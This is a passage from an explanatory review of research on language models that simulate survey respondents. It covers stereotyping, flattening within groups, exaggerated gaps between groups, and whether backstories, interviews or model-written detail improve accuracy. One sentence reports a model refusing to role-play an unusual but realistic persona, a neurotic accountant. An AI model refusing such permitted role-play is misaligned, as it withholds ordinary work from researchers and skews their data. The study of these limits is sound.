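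Each model wrote short texts about other people, such as a German who is always on time (which fits a stereotype), one who isn't, or one who hates mice. The researchers relied on a theory that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype. "He is punctual" is abstract, while "he arrived at ten past nine" is concrete. They scored each text's concreteness from 1 to 5, measured how specific its words were, and counted its negations.

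Adding a persona hardly changed the scores. For Qwen2.5-72B, the texts that fitted a stereotype averaged 2.99 for concreteness when the assistant wrote them, 2.95 for the political personas and 2.98 for the generational ones. Personas from Generation Z also described their own generation in much the same style as the older personas did. The wording did change, and the personas' texts scored between 0.36 and 0.51 against the assistant's on a 0-to-1 measure of shared word sequences.

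Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the models' texts are stereotyped whichever persona writes them. Their measure can't support that conclusion, because it barely distinguished a German persona described as punctual from one described as hating mice. The result is better evidence that the models have a default style that persists when the persona changes.

Their reading of 720 responses from the two largest models gives more direct evidence of stereotypes, though it covered only ten pairings of a group with a trait. The responses were consistently positive regardless of persona, and "resilience to hardship" kept appearing in descriptions of marginalised groups.

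## Whether simulated people exaggerate real differences between groups

Self-descriptions can show that a model's writing contains stereotypes, but survey answers allow a stricter test. Thousands of real people have answered the same questions, so researchers can check whether two simulated groups differ more than the real ones do. Researchers use "stereotyping" for three different results of these checks, and a model can produce one without the others.

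### Three things called stereotyping

Suppose bus drivers and cardiologists rate their trust in banks from 0 to 10. The drivers average 5 and the cardiologists 6, and both groups include people at 0 and at 10.

A model may guess the group average because it lacks the information to make a better guess. If a researcher asks for the rating of one driver, Ray Pruitt of Toledo, 5 is a sensible answer. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women with identical demographic profiles, one of whom consumes 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model that sees only the profile can't tell them apart. If it guesses 1,500 for both, it is off by 700 each time, but that guess has the smallest total squared error of any single number.

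A model may also understate how much the members of a group differ. In a simulated sample of a hundred drivers, almost everyone answers 4, 5 or 6. The average is right, but the drivers who don't trust banks at all and those who trust them completely are missing. In the extreme case, the model gives every driver the group average.

A model may exaggerate the differences between groups. The simulated drivers' trust in banks averages 3 and the cardiologists' averages 8, although members of each group may still disagree with one another. A pollster would conclude that occupation matters much more than it does.

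### Less variety within each group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for flattening with 3,200 human participants and 16 identities, such as "a Black woman", "a Baby Boomer" and "a person with impaired vision". People and models wrote free-form answers to questions about immigration, healthcare and what it is like to have that identity in the United States. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, all from 2023.

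For each identity and question, the researchers compared 100 answers from members of the group with 100 from each model. They used four measures of variety: how many word sequences were rare in the other answers, two measures of spread in meaning, and how many of five multiple-choice categories the answers fell into. The models' answers were less varied than the group members' for nearly every identity on nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five categories.

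When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. The models' answers missed more complicated experiences that the human participants brought up, such as using both "he" and "they", or disagreements over who counts as non-binary.

Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix its lack of variety. Wang and colleagues raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. It used as many rare word sequences as people only at 1.4, where it wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on the other three measures.

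They argue that flattening comes from the way developers train language models, because training rewards the more likely output. This is doubtful for pretraining. Suppose 60% of a group's members in the training text answer yes to some question, and a model gives "yes" a probability of p. Its average penalty under the usual training objective is

penalty = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln (1 − p)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model's probability of saying yes is 0.6, and it rises to 1.85 when that probability is 0.99. So pretraining discourages a model from ignoring the 40% who say no. Post-training is a more likely cause, since Karouzos and colleagues measured large losses of diversity at that stage, and developers had trained all four of these models to follow instructions.

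Flattening can persist even when the persona description is much longer. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profiles of 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, along with each person's answers to 258 survey questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before the next survey began, so the model can't have memorised the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real ones. 85% of the simulated residents walked "a few times a week", but only 16% of the real ones did. The researchers set the temperature to 0.3, which probably contributed to the lower variance.

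Wang and colleagues also found signs that the models' portrayals resemble outsiders' ideas of a group. They asked some participants to answer as a member of a group they didn't belong to. When asked what it is like to have their identity, the models' White personas gave answers closer to these imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for personas with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary personas. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

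The same models exaggerated the differences between groups. Their answers varied more from one identity to the next than the answers of real group members did, or even those of outsiders imitating them. A model can therefore understate the variety within each group while overstating the differences between groups.

### Political views and confidence in banks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how strongly group labels determine simulated answers. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with responses from 63 countries. Each model received demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents per question and predicted each person's answer. The US profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, while the international ones gave age group, sex, education, country and whether the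 person lived in a town or the countryside.

The researchers compared the models with a lookup table built from the real answers of a separate half of the respondents. It returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. The last two columns of the results table show how much more of the variation in answers a group label explains than it does for real people, given as a median increase in percentage points.

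| Predictor | Correct, US survey | Correct, world survey | Extra variation explained, US | Extra variation explained, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 5.1 | 13.6 |

No model beat the lookup table at predicting individuals, and all of them did much worse on the world survey. Partial credit for near misses didn't change this. The comparison favors the lookup table, though, because it contains thousands of real answers to the test questions, while the models received only a profile. Anyone who already has such data would get better predictions by using it, but the evidence of stereotyping is in the last two columns, not in the low accuracy itself.

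In both families, the larger model exaggerated the importance of group labels more than the smaller one did, on both surveys. This pattern may not hold generally, since it comes from only two pairs of models, all less capable than the strongest models of December 2026. Still, it is evidence against the idea that greater capability alone will remove the problem.

Some questions showed far more exaggeration than the medians suggest. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Political views also explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers on whether women should look after the home while men go out to work,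 compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

Part of this could come from the prompt, which asked the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer. The best guess for any one person is the most common answer among people with the same profile, and guessing this way can exaggerate a difference between groups or erase it. It may have exaggerated the difference on the question about women and the home. It doesn't explain the result for banks well, because the political groups answered so similarly that their most common answer is probably the same. Political views would then explain none of the variation in the model's answers. The models seem to have linked confidence in banks to politics much more closely than real people's answers justify.

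Chen and colleagues also asked the models for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice. The overall percentages came much closer to the real ones, but group labels still explained too much of the variation in answers.

### From 1.5% to 67%

The share of variation that a label explains depends on both the gaps between groups and the variety within them:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

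Between-group variance measures how far the groups' averages are from the overall average, and within-group variance measures how far individuals are from their own group's average. In real people's answers about confidence in banks, roughly 1.5% of the variance is between groups and 98.5% is within them.

Suppose a model makes every gap between groups four times as large. Variance depends on squared distances, so the variance between groups grows 16-fold, from 1.5 to 24, and the share explained becomes 24 / (24 + 98.5), or about 20%. Reaching 67% also requires less variety within the groups. If individuals are typically a third as far from their group's average as before, the variance within groups shrinks to a ninth of its previous size.

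| | Between groups | Within groups | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1.5 | 98.5 | 1.5% |
| Gaps four times as large | 24 | 98.5 | 20% |
| Variety within groups cut to a third | 1.5 | 10.9 | 12% |
| Both changes | 24 | 10.9 | 69% |

This example is illustrative and doesn't reproduce any model's answers. The fourfold figure comes from the upper part of the range that Chen and colleagues found across many questions, and the gaps between political groups may not all grow by the same factor.

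Wider gaps alone could hardly produce 67%, because the gaps would have to be about 11.5 times their real size. The real gap of 11 percentage points would then become 127 points, which is impossible.

Chen and colleagues use "flattening" to mean the loss of differences between groups, and they describe their result as the opposite. Flattening can also mean making the members of one group too alike, which raises the share explained and probably accounts for part of the 67%.

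A gap measured in standard deviations has the same ambiguity, because it grows when the answers become less varied. In Bafna and colleagues' study, the average variance fell from 0.10 to 0.06, which by itself would make a gap of the right size look about 29% larger. This may be one reason GPT-4.1 predicted the direction of group differences better than their size. It got the direction right on 86% of questions when comparing city and county residents, and on the same share when comparing Black and White residents. It was right on only 52% when comparing conservatives and liberals, but the new questions were mostly about local matters such as shops, travel and open windows, on which the two groups hardly differed.

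### Wrong conclusions about which group to target

Exaggerated differences matter to anyone who uses simulated people to decide whom a product or campaign should target. For each question, Chen and colleagues calculated the percentage of each group that gave a high answer, then subtracted the lowest percentage from the highest to get the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gaps were typically 2.3 times the real ones on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. Across all the models and both kinds of prompt, the typical gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real one.

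Sonnet's simulated answers also put the wrong group highest in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, the simulated gap was at least 25 points when the real gap was 10 or less. This figure reached 41% for Haiku and the larger Llama. On a question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between levels of education, while simulated answers differed by 74.

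Some of this inflation may be due to chance. The human percentages come from the full surveys, but each model gave only about 200 answers per US question, counting two runs for each respondent. If seven political groups share those answers equally, each has about 28. Even if a model gave every group the same 20% chance of a high answer, random variation would put the highest and lowest groups about 20 points apart on average, and would often put the wrong group first. The problem is worse for countries, since 63 of them would have about three answers each.

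The figures for wrong targets and false gaps are therefore less reliable than they look, as are the smaller increases in the table of models. The largest effects are much less likely to be due to chance. With seven groups and 200 answers, differences between groups would explain only about 3% of the variation by chance, far below 67%, and chance is also unlikely to produce a 74-point gap.

### Describing a group and speaking as its members

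Models also exaggerate differences between groups when they aren't asked to play a persona. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political issues. They compared the answers with the positions Democrats and Republicans reported for themselves in the American National Election Studies. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, all now old.

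They measured the exaggeration with a number γ, using the formula

position the model gives a party = real average + γ × (real average − other party's real average)

If γ is 0, the model is accurate, and if γ is 1, it moves the party away from its rival by the actual distance between them. On the health insurance scale, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, a gap of 1.8. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, so γ is 2.0 / 1.8, or about 1.1. It placed the Democratic Party at 2.3, for a gap of 4.6.

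Averaged over the ten issues, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. It was 0.44 when people placed the parties, so people exaggerated too, but less than any of the models. The errors were larger on defence spending, where Republicans' most distinctive answer isn't their most common one, than on a general scale from liberal to conservative, where the same answer is both. This fits Bordalo and co-authors' theory that stereotypes form around distinctive traits, but two issues are too few to confirm it.

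The comparison probably overstates the models' error. A party's position isn't the average opinion of its voters, and the parties' politicians may be further apart than their voters are. The survey also goes back decades, so an average over those years could understate how far apart the parties are now. The people who placed the parties answered the same question as the models, but any who didn't know and chose the middle of the scale would have pulled the human averages closer together.

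Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 70B and suggest that post-training may increase the exaggeration, but their figures are too mixed to support this. The base model placed the parties closer together than the chat model did on three issues, further apart on three and equally far apart on three. On the remaining issue, it put the parties in the wrong order.

Other researchers have found that models describe groups more accurately than they impersonate them. Grief-Albert and colleagues reported this for economic opinions, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with a similar result. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) gives a more recent example. In a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults under 35 were lonelier than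 those aged 65 or over, by 0.89 to 1.30 points on a scale from 3 to 9.

The younger group is actually lonelier, but some simulated respondents fit the common stereotype that old people are the lonely ones. Mistral Small 4 made the older group clearly lonelier in three of the countries, by 0.93 to 1.37 points. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, reversed the real difference in Italy and Poland and made it too small in France and Sweden. These errors reversed or shrank the real difference rather than exaggerating it. The third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got the direction right in every country but made both age groups less lonely than they are.

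Li and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the distribution of scores in each age group directly, without role-play. Errors in the estimated age gap fell in every country for both Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra. In France, where younger people scored 1.00 points higher, Terra's direct estimate was 0.95, compared with 0.23 when it simulated individual respondents. The requests also differed in format, because simulated people answered three separate questions while the direct estimate covered the total score. Still, Terra's direct estimate for France was nearly correct, so its error when simulating respondents can't come only from missing information about the group.

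### Personas whose politics hardly matter

In Xiao and colleagues' ethical scenarios, by contrast, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers, far too little to suggest stereotyping. They call their broader finding "persona collapse", meaning that personas that differ in many attributes still respond alike. The small model Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 scenarios.

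They measured variety by the number of options that a population effectively uses:

effective options = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

where each p is the proportion of personas choosing one of the five answers. The result is 1 if everybody agrees and 5 if the personas divide equally. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20 on the ethical scenarios, which is about what a split of 90% to 10% would give. Qwen3-32B averaged 1.83.

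These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues'. A model that gives almost every persona the same answer is still flattening them, but its answers vary little, and group labels may explain none of that variation, leaving no gap between groups.

The low figure for ideology may be realistic. Each scenario is a personal dispute in which the persona decides whether the narrator or the other people are in the wrong, and a Republican and a Democrat could easily agree about that. The real figure for confidence in banks was also low, at 1.5%. But Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so we can't tell whether 0.5% is accurate.

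The instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues told the models to base their predictions only on the profile, which encourages them to use every label. In the ethical scenarios, the prompt described the persona and then told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which might lead even a committed partisan to set politics aside.

The same models exaggerated differences enormously when a questionnaire asked about personality traits in the description. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 standard deviations between "high" and "low" personas can be converted into a share explained. For two groups of equal size that are d standard deviations apart,

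share explained = d² / (d² + 4)

so a gap of this size corresponds to about 98%. Ideology explained 0.2% of the same model's answers to the ethical scenarios. The contrast could come from the questions, the instructions or both. To separate those two influences, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same models under both sets of instructions, and to a sample of real people.

None of these measures would detect a stereotype that leads a model to refuse a persona. Xiao and colleagues deliberately kept some unusual but realistic personas, including a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. In one case, a model refused to play such a person, partly because someone so volatile might not suit "a stable accounting career". A refusal adds no answer to the data, so the simulated population contains one fewer accountant with those traits.

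## Whether more detail makes personas less stereotyped

If models exaggerate group differences because labels contain too little information about a person, more detailed descriptions should reduce the exaggeration. Researchers have tested this with life stories, interviews and long lists of attributes, and the results seem to conflict. Some fuller descriptions bring simulated answers closer to those of real people, while others make the answers less accurate or the personas more alike.

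### Life stories written by base models

A backstory is a first-person life narrative that serves as a persona description. For *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues collected about 10,000 backstories by repeatedly prompting base models with "Tell me about yourself". In one, a narrator in their sixties recalls a poor childhood in the backwoods, where breakfast was sometimes a bowl of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.

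The prompt didn't specify who should be speaking, so the researchers had to work out each narrator's demographics afterwards. They asked the model about the narrator's age, income, party and so on several times per story, and counted how often it gave each answer. They then matched each real survey respondent to a story. If the respondent has traits t₁, t₂ and t₃, the weight of a match is

weight = P(t₁ | story) × P(t₂ | story) × P(t₃ | story)

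Suppose Ray, the bus driver from Toledo, were a respondent. If 95% of answers about a story's narrator say he is male, 60% say he is aged 50 to 64 and 40% say he is Republican, the story's weight for Ray would be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.23. The simpler of two matching methods would give Ray the story with the highest weight. The researchers then added each respondent's real labels to the matched story and asked the survey questions.

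They compared this with two descriptions that contained only labels, on questions from three Pew surveys. The error in this table is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. The distance between random halves of the real respondents was 0.06 to 0.09.

| Survey topic | Model | Labels as a biography | Labels as questions and answers | Backstory plus labels |
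|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | Llama 3 70B | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Politics | Llama 3 70B | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| AI and human enhancement | Llama 3 70B | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| Food and medicine | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| Politics | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 |
| AI and human enhancement | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 |

With Llama, the backstories were best on all three surveys, but only by 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, the plain biography was better on two of them. All the errors were several times larger than the difference between two halves of the real sample.

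A control experiment shows that a long story with the right labels can increase error when it describes the wrong sort of person. On the food and medicine survey, the researchers also attached the respondents' labels to stories chosen at random. Llama's error rose to 0.270, higher than with either description that had no story.

The backstories also didn't close the accuracy gap between racial groups. On the same survey, Llama's error fell from 0.250 with questions and answers to 0.233 with backstories for White respondents, and from 0.323 to 0.311 for other racial groups, so the gap grew slightly.

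*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) generated much longer stories by asking base models interview questions from the American Voices Project, an oral history collection. The model generated each answer with its earlier answers in context, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted them, such as conflicting claims about where the narrator had always lived. The stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000, ten times the average length in the earlier collection.

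The researchers tested these personas on what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other. For example, real partisans overestimate how willing the other party is to subvert democracy. The test can reveal whether a model answers like a member of the party or like an outsider's idea of one. The longer backstories made answers up to 87% closer to real ones than earlier methods, and both the length and the consistency of the stories contributed. The test also shows that a realistic persona may need to hold stereotypes, since many real people do.

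Moon and colleagues used similar long backstories in their 2026 replications of money-sharing games. In the replication of the 2019 study, personas with only labels favoured their own party too little, and the backstories corrected most of the shortfall.

| | Real people | Labels only | Long backstories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra given to own party, Democrats | 2.46 | 1.77 to 2.21 | 2.58 to 2.62 |
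| Extra given to own party, Republicans | 2.33 | 1.23 to 1.87 | 1.87 to 2.37 |

In a replication of a 2015 study, the labels instead made the gap too large for Qwen-2.5 72B. Its Democrats gave their own party 0.89 to 1.66 more with labels and 0.72 more with backstories, while real Democrats gave 0.66 more. The backstories therefore widened a gap that was too small and narrowed one that was too large, which suggests that they did more than weaken the labels. But they were less accurate than labels in one trust game, where the gap for Mistral's Democrats was 1.49 with backstories and 2.20 with a biography of labels, compared with a real gap of 2.11.

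### Interviews with a thousand people

Interviews can show whether detail helps a model reproduce a particular person, unlike backstories, whose invented narrators have no real counterpart. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer about their life and views on society. The transcripts average 6,491 words. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

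The researchers first ran the simulations with GPT-4o and later repeated them with Claude Opus 5.5, which is much closer to the strongest models of December 2026 than most models tested in this field. The table shows the Claude Opus 5.5 results. Before scoring, the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions.

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
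|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using the labels was about one percentage point more accurate than ignoring the individual altogether, while using the interview was ten points more accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier result for interview-based agents as 85% of participants' own consistency. The same ratio here is 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because labels alone reach 76% by the same calculation and the most common answer reaches 75%.

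Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping directly, by checking whether a simulation's answers agreed more with the real person or with a simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on the short self-written paragraph agreed more with the label-based simulation, by 15.6 percentage points, while those based on the interview and survey answers combined agreed more with the real person, by 3.6 points.

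Some of what this test counts as a stereotype may be the model's default character. In a related check, simulations based on labels matched the real person 61% of the time but matched a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time.

The fuller descriptions reduced both the exaggeration of differences between groups and the flattening within them. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.57 in the label-based simulations, 0.38 in those based on two hours of interview and a long survey, and 0.26 among the real participants. Ideology therefore accounted for about 32%, 14% and 7% of the variation in answers, respectively, so its share was still about twice the real one with the fuller descriptions. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% of the real figure with labels to 87% with interviews and surveys.

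Accuracy became more equal between some groups and less equal between others. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answer. The gap by education shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, and interviews without the survey answers doubled the gap by race, from 1.8 points to 3.6.

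In the economic games, more detail didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with labels and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, about the same as the error from predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of added detail, because the interview replaced the list of labels in the prompt, so the model also had fewer explicit labels. If labels act as instructions, removing the list could explain why ideology had less influence. But it can't explain the gain in accuracy, because a method that ignores the individual gets only 59.3% right.

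A further experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that label-only personas are distorted both because labels contain too little information about the individual and because models use them poorly. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' real answers to the same questions. The trained model got 62.2% right when given only labels and 75.2% when given interviews and surveys, so training on real answers did little for accuracy without information about the individual. But training with labels alone still closed 28% of the gap between simulated and real answers on the typical measure of distortion, compared with 69% for training with the full descriptions. Developers can therefore reduce part of the distortion without adding any detail.

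Three of the researchers founded the simulation company Simile after collecting the data. They revised the paper after founding it.

### Detail that a model writes from the labels

Interviewing a thousand people is expensive, so many developers ask a model to fill in the details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that this can make a simulation much worse. They began with 1,000 personas per US state, each with only an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. A model then added attributes in stages. It first chose an income, education and occupation from fixed categories, then described politics and leisure in its own words, and finally wrote a free-form description.

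When Llama 3.1 70B wrote personas and voted as them in a simulated 2024 presidential election, the personas containing only census data came closest to the real result. The vote moved left as the model wrote more, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training. The pattern also held when one open-weight model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

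The drift went beyond elections. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap ordinary one, to value the humanities above science and engineering, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real-world answers to compare with these responses, so they could show the direction of the change but not the error. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as they got longer.

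The weighted average over characters shows why this kind of detail has so little to offer. If a model writes a story from the labels and then answers from the story, the overall result is

P(answer | labels) = Σ P(answer | labels, story) × P(story | labels)

where the sum runs over every story the model might write. If the model writes the stories in realistic proportions and answers realistically for each one, the total is what an accurate model would have answered from the labels alone. The story adds no information about any real person. If the proportions are wrong, the mistake goes straight into the result.

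For example, suppose that in some town 80% of people who volunteer at a food co-op vote Democratic, and 40% of everyone else does. If 10% of the town volunteers, the Democratic share is 44%. A model that tends to write warm, community-minded characters might make 70% of them volunteers. The simulated share would then be 68%, even though the model has the right voting rate for each group, because it invented too many volunteers.

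The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is consistent with the drift, since chat models tend to write supportive and positive characters. If post-training caused the bias, stories written by base models should do less damage, but the evidence is mixed. In their 2024 study, Moon and colleagues also had base models write backstories from respondents' labels. With Llama, these backstories did worse on all three surveys than stories written freely and matched to respondents afterwards, but with Mixtral they did better on all three.

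Newer chat models don't reliably benefit from more detail either. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models the demographics of real survey respondents, either alone or with a life story written from those demographics. One task was to predict how well each respondent could tell real headlines from fake ones, scored from 0 to 1. Adding the story raised the average error from 0.257 to 0.304 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.192 to 0.203 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It lowered the error from 0.235 to 0.217 for DeepSeek V3.2.

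Ye and colleagues also measured how strongly a label predicted an attitude in GPT-5.2's answers, which is closer to a test of stereotyping. Among real respondents, education barely correlated with support for reducing income differences (0.04). The simulated correlation was 0.11 with demographics alone and 0.15 with a story. For software developers, the real correlation between seniority and liking AI tools was also 0.04, but adding a story lowered the simulated one from 0.13 to 0.11. Two correlations are too few to establish a trend, but they are no evidence that a model-written story reliably weakens stereotypes.

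### Variety among the personas

Other researchers have measured whether fuller descriptions make personas more varied, but not whether the personas' answers are accurate. In *More Is Not More*, Yao put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to seven chat models, which answered as 20 invented people, each described at four levels of detail. For comparison, the models also answered each question 20 times with no persona. Yao used another model to extract the individual opinions from the answers and measured how much they differed in meaning.

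One sentence giving an occupation made the largest difference, increasing variety on roughly four-fifths of the questions or more for every model. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location brought no consistent gain and reduced variety in three models. A 60-word list of attributes was hardly different from the shorter list. The 150-word life story increased variety again in all seven models, but only slightly. People who compared some of the answers without knowing which description had produced them judged the occupation-only answer broader in 38% of cases and the answer with extra labels broader in 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

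Part of the large first increase in variety comes from the design, because twenty different occupations will naturally produce more variety than one prompt run twenty times. The occupations could add variety even if the personas were stereotypes, since a nurse who talks only about hospitals and a farmer who talks only about the weather hold different opinions. Yao suggests that the extra labels may have reduced variety by triggering stereotypes, but this remains a guess because the experiment added several labels at once and didn't measure stereotyping. The experiment also had no human answers to show how much variety would be realistic.

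Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, recorded a model's internal activity while it answered a fixed set of questions as each persona. They averaged the activity into one vector per persona and measured the distances between the vectors. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a style of making decisions and a personal background. The distances shrank as they added detail, whereas they should have grown if each addition made the personas more distinct.

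| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | −23% |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 7.81 | 3.60 | −54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | −35% |
| Qwen 72B, chat | 14.38 | 5.90 | −59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | −29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chat | 14.19 | 6.43 | −55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this "persona manifold collapse" and conclude that richer descriptions reduce diversity, particularly in chat models. But the extra attributes may have removed some caricature rather than real individuality. With all five attributes, each chat model's personas are about as far apart as its base model's. The large difference is in the first column, where personas with only an age and a gender are much further apart in the chat models than in the base models. Chat models also exaggerate the differences between groups in surveys. The distances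 alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how far apart the vectors of realistic personas should be.

The same researchers found that personas with only an age and a gender correctly predicted whether a company's social media post would attract high or low engagement about 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Detailed profiles of the brand's ideal customers scored between 47% and 54%. But these profiles also covered a narrower audience, because ideal customers are by definition people the brand appeals to. The result is therefore only weak evidence that detail itself makes predictions worse, though it is a good reason not to predict the public's reaction from a company's ideal customers.

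### Whether authorship, relevance and measurement explain the conflict

The sharpest contrast is between interviews, which made simulations more accurate, and model-written attributes, which turned every state Democratic. The results differ because an interview contains facts that the model couldn't have worked out from the labels, while a story the model writes from those labels contains only its guesses.

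But having real people describe themselves isn't enough. Participants in Park and colleagues' study wrote paragraphs about themselves, and those paragraphs predicted their answers no better than labels did. The paragraphs were short and included demographic details, so they may have contained little that was relevant to the survey.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) test relevance better in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, because they based their personas on real people's behaviour. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a person's film reviews, shopping history or answers to an unrelated survey, and had it describe that person. They then simulated groups such as women or Democrats with 30 of these personas each, and compared them with a persona that had a single label, such as "You are Male".

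On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.151 with the single label, 0.163 with personas from shopping histories and 0.169 with personas from film reviews. On three of the five surveys tested, no persona from an unrelated source beat the label, partly because the model had to guess each person's demographics and sometimes put a persona in the wrong group. When Lee and colleagues assigned personas from one of the other surveys using their true demographics, the distance on the General Social Survey fell from 0.184 to 0.159, still no better than the label. On some other surveys, the corrected personas did slightly better than the label.

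Personas based on answers to the same survey did help, and they helped more as the researchers used more answers. With 80% of the questions available to describe each person, the distance on the remaining questions was lower than with a single label in all three random splits (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169). Film reviews are as individual as opinions on social questions, but they are much less informative about a person's other answers in an opinion survey.

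Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found a similar pattern with 391 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements on topics such as universal basic income, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to predict the second rating. Adding a participant's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference, but the models needed the participant's real first rating to make useful predictions. The first rating is an extreme case of a relevant detail, because it was also the correct answer for the many people who didn't change their minds.

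Whether a detail is relevant to the question therefore seems to matter more than whether it is individuating or a label. A party label can be highly relevant to a question about taxes, while Ray's accordions are individuating but irrelevant to it. The human evidence on relevant details also supports this.

Relevant detail can include the answer itself. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews explicitly contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten, with varying confidence. For example, one participant said they were enrolled in school, which suggests that they have no supervisor at work. If the model got 60% of the explicitly answered questions right from labels and 100% from the interview, that would add four points to its overall score. The total gain over labels was nine points, so at least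 half of it would have to come from inference.

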